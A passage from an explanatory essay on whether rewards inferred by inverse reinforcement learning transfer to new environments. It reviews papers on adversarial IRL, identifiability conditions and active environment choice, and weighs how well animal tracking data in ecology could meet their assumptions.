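The ant trained on the inferred reward learned to turn around and crawl with its two hind legs, while ants trained with the other methods in the table didn't move forward at all. Its score was still well below the 315.5 of an ant trained on the true reward.

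The inferred reward clearly did better here, but inferring a reward does not always work better than copying a policy. In the maze, the copied policy scored better than the older IRL method. Even adversarial IRL failed there when its reward could depend on actions, because that reward favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

An agent with an inferred reward could also practise in the altered maze or body before its test, whereas the copied policy had no further training. Inferred rewards are supposed to transfer through this kind of retraining, but an ecologist who wanted the same advantage would need a simulation of the new landscape good enough to practise in.

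Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On a simulated running robot in its original environment, the state-only version of adversarial IRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could use actions and 1,643 for GAIL. The drop was much smaller on the other three tasks. A state-only reward can't represent effort, for example, unless the state includes it.

In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) consider the state-only assumption too strict for many environments. They also identify another reason why adversarial rewards transfer badly. By the end of training, the discriminator has been trained for a long time on nearly expert behaviour and may no longer score a beginner's behaviour accurately, so its reward can mislead an agent that starts from scratch. Their method uses discriminators saved throughout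 training and withholds information about the next state from them. On four simulated robots with altered dynamics, it earned higher returns than the adversarial methods they compared it with.

Transfer also depends on the training algorithm. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) tested five transfers between mazes or between ant bodies. Their best version of adversarial IRL outperformed a copied policy and came close to an agent trained on the true reward. The same basic method performed poorly when they used a different learning algorithm to recover the reward. A transfer can therefore fail because of the training, even when the behaviour did reveal the reward.

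### How different do the environments have to be?

Zhang and colleagues also give a condition for recovering a state-only reward from one expert. Let P be the table of probabilities that the expert moves from each state to each other state, and let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The condition is

rank of (P − I) = number of states − 1

Roughly, this holds unless the expert's movements divide the environment into separate regions that it never leaves. Zhang and colleagues call the condition necessary and sufficient, and prove that it almost always holds in large environments whose transition probabilities are drawn at random. Real landscapes are quite different, because an elk can move directly only to nearby ground, while in a random draw nearly any state can lead directly to any other. The proof allows for some obstacles, but in the paper's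 simulations wider barriers moved the results further from the ideal case.

The condition also seems too weak. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an expert that can be in one of two places and prefers the second. In the first environment, every action leads to the first place 75% of the time and the second place 25% of the time. Because the actions make no difference, the expert chooses among them at random. It would do the same if it preferred the first place, so the reversed reward fits its behaviour perfectly. Yet P − I has rank one, as Zhang and colleagues' condition requires for two states. The condition misses the problem because the rank describes only where the expert goes, and a reward can show in behaviour only if the expert's choices affect where it goes.

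Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the example to show a weakness in a different condition, which concerns two experts with the same reward in different environments. In each environment, there is some shaping that the observer cannot detect. The condition requires that the only shaping undetectable in both is a constant. An observer who knows both policies exactly can then recover the reward up to a constant. Suppose the second environment gives one action a tiny influence over where the expert ends up. The condition then holds, but the expert's choices are still so close to random that the reversed reward fits almost perfectly. An observer with any realistic amount of data would find the two rewards nearly impossible to distinguish.

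The mistake would matter in a third environment, where the expert can decide whether to stay in the second place. Under the soft choice rule with a noise level of one and the example's discount factor of 0.9, an agent with the true reward stays 66% of the time, compared with 36% for an agent with the reversed reward.

Since finite data never determine a reward exactly, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define transfer with a margin of error. An inferred reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in every one of them, the best policy for the inferred reward earns a true reward within ε of the highest possible. This standard is demanding because a loss greater than ε in a single environment is enough to fail it.

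They also replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle between the two sets of hidden shaping. The angle is zero if the second environment reveals nothing more about the reward, and it grows as the environments become more different in the relevant way. With everything else fixed, their bound on the loss in a new environment is proportional to

how badly the inferred reward fits the experts ÷ sin²(angle ÷ 2)

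The divisor is 0.25 for an angle of 60° and 0.0027 for 6°, so the same misfit allows a loss about 90 times as large at the smaller angle. The omitted constants also tend to be large, so the bound guarantees little unless the reward fits the experts extremely well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the bound describes the worst case and that typical results may be better.

A reward learned from only one expert can be guaranteed to transfer to environments similar enough to the original. This agrees with the ecological finding that habitat models did better where conditions resembled those in the training data, though the theorem behind this guarantee measures similarity by where actions lead rather than by the mix of habitats.

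A test of the theory used a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and each supplied between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. The new environments had either a south wind or no wind and rearranged controls. Stronger winds made the two experts' environments more different, and the inferred reward then transferred better, as the theory predicted. The experiment didn't compare the inferred reward with a policy copied from the experts, so it doesn't show whether inferring a reward works better than copying.

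### Choosing which environments to watch

If some pairs of environments reveal much more than others, an observer should choose them carefully. Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing them in 2026. The observer starts with a list of environments, watches the expert once in each, and repeats this until it has a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it picks whichever environment should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in at least one environment on the list.

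The guarantee assumes that the expert has the same reward everywhere and follows the soft choice rule with a known noise level. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows the dynamics of every environment. Under these assumptions, and given enough data, the largest loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. If an unlisted environment depends on some part of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals, it can add a further loss that no amount of extra data will remove.

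In one experiment, the environments were mazes with three possible goals. Active choice of mazes, without the initial cycle, needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a fixed rotation did with 100. It often picked mazes in which every goal was blocked off. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that the reachable places were all equally good. A direct walk to a goal wouldn't have shown this. Watching an elk in a valley with no accessible meadow might be useful for the same reason.

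Another experiment compared inferred rewards with copied policies. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions, then was tested in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the largest loss (lower is better), multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The first column is for training environments that differed to a similar degree, and the second is for sets in which some were near-duplicates and others were very different.

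| Method | Evenly varied training environments | Unevenly varied training environments |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, environments chosen actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred reward, environments watched in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copied policy, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

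The copied policy did better in both columns when the data came from one environment, but the inferred reward did better when the data came from several. In the first column, the number of environments mattered far more than the choice between reward and policy. A policy copied from several environments had about a quarter of the loss of a reward inferred from one. In the second column, a policy copied from one environment did almost as well as a reward inferred from all ten in rotation.

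Inferring a reward can give worse results than copying a policy. One environment leaves part of the reward undetermined, so the estimate can contain errors that don't affect behaviour there. A likely explanation is that planning then amplifies these errors, because the agent heads for whatever the estimate overvalues, which a copied policy doesn't tend to do. GAIL did worst of all, with losses of 26.62 and 96.06. Villin and colleagues appear to have used its discriminator as a reward, which Fu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues warn against.

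The copied policies in these comparisons were weaker than a habitat model would be. Every state in the experiment had its own feature, so a policy could learn what to do in state 7 but not in meadows generally. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, the copied policy acts at random wherever the expert has never been, which helps explain its meaningless behaviour in the new environment. A better argument against copying, from the same paper, is that a copied policy may break a rule that exists only in the new environment, while an agent planning with a reward can take that rule into account. Neither comparison shows how an inferred reward would perform against an SSF.

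More accurate estimates also don't always lead to better decisions. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests transfer in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight possible treatments. The usual approach estimates the reward in the first environment and then plans with it in the second. The paper instead estimates both steps together, so that errors from the first have less effect on the second. With the smallest data set, this cut the error in the estimated values of patient states from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from the treatment decisions fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method made similarly good decisions even though its reward estimate was over three times less accurate than the usual approach's. The study compares only ways of transferring rewards, so it doesn't show whether copying the doctors would have done worse.

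### When the observer is wrong about how the agent chooses

All these methods assume that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They call the link between reward and behaviour a planner, and it includes any biases and mistakes. Their first result is that any reward can explain any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. Suppose an elk always takes the path to a meadow. The table gives four explanations:

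| What the elk wants | How it chooses | Prediction if the path moves |
|---|---|---|
| To be in meadow | Takes the best option | It follows the new path |
| To avoid meadow | Takes the worst option | It follows the new path |
| To make exactly the moves it was seen making | Looks one step ahead | It keeps to the old route |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits | It keeps to the old route |

Nothing in the elk's movements rules out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. It makes the same predictions as the first in every environment, so someone who only wants to know where the elk will go doesn't need to choose between them, but a manager who wants to give elk what they like does. The last two explanations are a problem even for prediction, because they reduce the inferred reward to a copied policy.

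Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference makes the problem worse. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, the explanations in the last two rows are among the simplest possible, since they contain little beyond a record of the behaviour. The explanation in the second row is about as simple as the one in the first. These arguments are partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.

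More environments don't solve this problem either. A record of the elk in ten valleys is a longer list of what it does in each situation, and researchers can build the same four types of explanation to fit it. Watching the elk after the path moved would rule out one set of fixed habits, but not a longer set that included the new path. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers have to add assumptions about the reward or the planner that they can't get from behaviour.

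For animals, some of these assumptions can come from biology. An elk that consistently sought out harm would leave few descendants, which is a good reason to reject the second explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that human goals match those of evolution, but the shorebird models used a similar assumption with some success.

Ordinary mistakes about the planner are a more practical concern. Suppose an elk can graze a small patch beside it, worth 2, or walk one step further to a larger patch, worth 4. Its discount factor is 0.5, so from where it stands the larger patch is also worth 2, and it chooses each patch half the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 1 would conclude that the patches are equally good. If both patches were beside the elk, it would choose the larger one 88% of the time, but the observer would predict 50%.

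More tracking from the original position wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the wrong model fits those data perfectly. Data from both positions would reveal it, because no pair of rewards produces both 50% and 88% with a discount factor of 1. Extra environments can therefore expose a wrong planner if the observer chooses from a short list of plausible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies when the list is unrestricted.

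Villin and colleagues, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, extend their guarantees to experts that don't quite follow the assumed rule. They do this by adding a term to the bound on the loss that depends on how far the expert's behaviour is from the best behaviour under that rule. This is reassuring if an animal departs from the rule only slightly. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's mistakes are often systematic, and an observer who treats systematic mistakes as random noise can draw the wrong conclusions from them.

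### Could tracking data meet these conditions?

The theory suggests four things to look for in data on wild animals:

| Condition | What the proofs assume | Closest match in tracking data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The same reward in every environment | The same animals before and after a change |
| Known dynamics | The probability of every move between states | Terrain maps and fitted movement kernels |
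| Varied environments | The same states with different routes between them | A new fence, road or crossing |
| Correct choice model | Soft choice with a known noise level and discount factor | Experiments that change one option at a time |

Animals of one species could plausibly share a reward, but this is hard to guarantee. The best model of the white storks had four different rewards, and an elk's reward for grass depends on whether it has eaten. Following the same animals through a change in their environment removes the differences between individuals, but not between seasons.

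The proofs also require both environments to have the same states, which two valleys don't because they consist of different places. An ecologist has to link the valleys through habitat features, which may not mean the same thing in each, like "shrubs" in the three French forests. A fence across an existing range avoids this problem because the places stay the same and only the routes change.

For the same reason, tracking animals in many landscapes, as ecologists do to fit a GFR, won't necessarily provide the right kind of variety. Ten valleys with different amounts of meadow might all have the same routes to water. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's angle can be calculated from estimated movement probabilities, and they show that small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in the angle. An ecologist could in principle use the angle to decide where to collar animals next, much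 as Villin and colleagues' observer picks its next environment.

The dynamics are easier to estimate for terrain than for anything that responds to the animals. A map can show that a gorge blocks the way, but not how fast a herd will eat the grass or where its competitors will go. The proofs also require the probabilities of moves the animals could have made but didn't. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assume that the expert has some chance of being in every state, but a collared elk may never enter much of its valley.

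The condition on the choice model is probably the hardest to meet. The stork study fixed the discount factor at 0.95. As the example of the two grass patches shows, a wrong value can fit the tracks perfectly and still give wrong predictions. Estimating the discount factor would require seeing the same animals choose between the same things at different distances.

The experiment in which researchers closed roe deer feeding sites comes fairly close to meeting the theory's conditions. The deer and the ground stayed the same, and the researchers knew exactly what had changed. But the deer had to discover each change, while the proofs assume that the expert already knows how its environment works. A deer that walked to a closed site might have wanted to be there, or it might not yet have known that the corn was out of reach.
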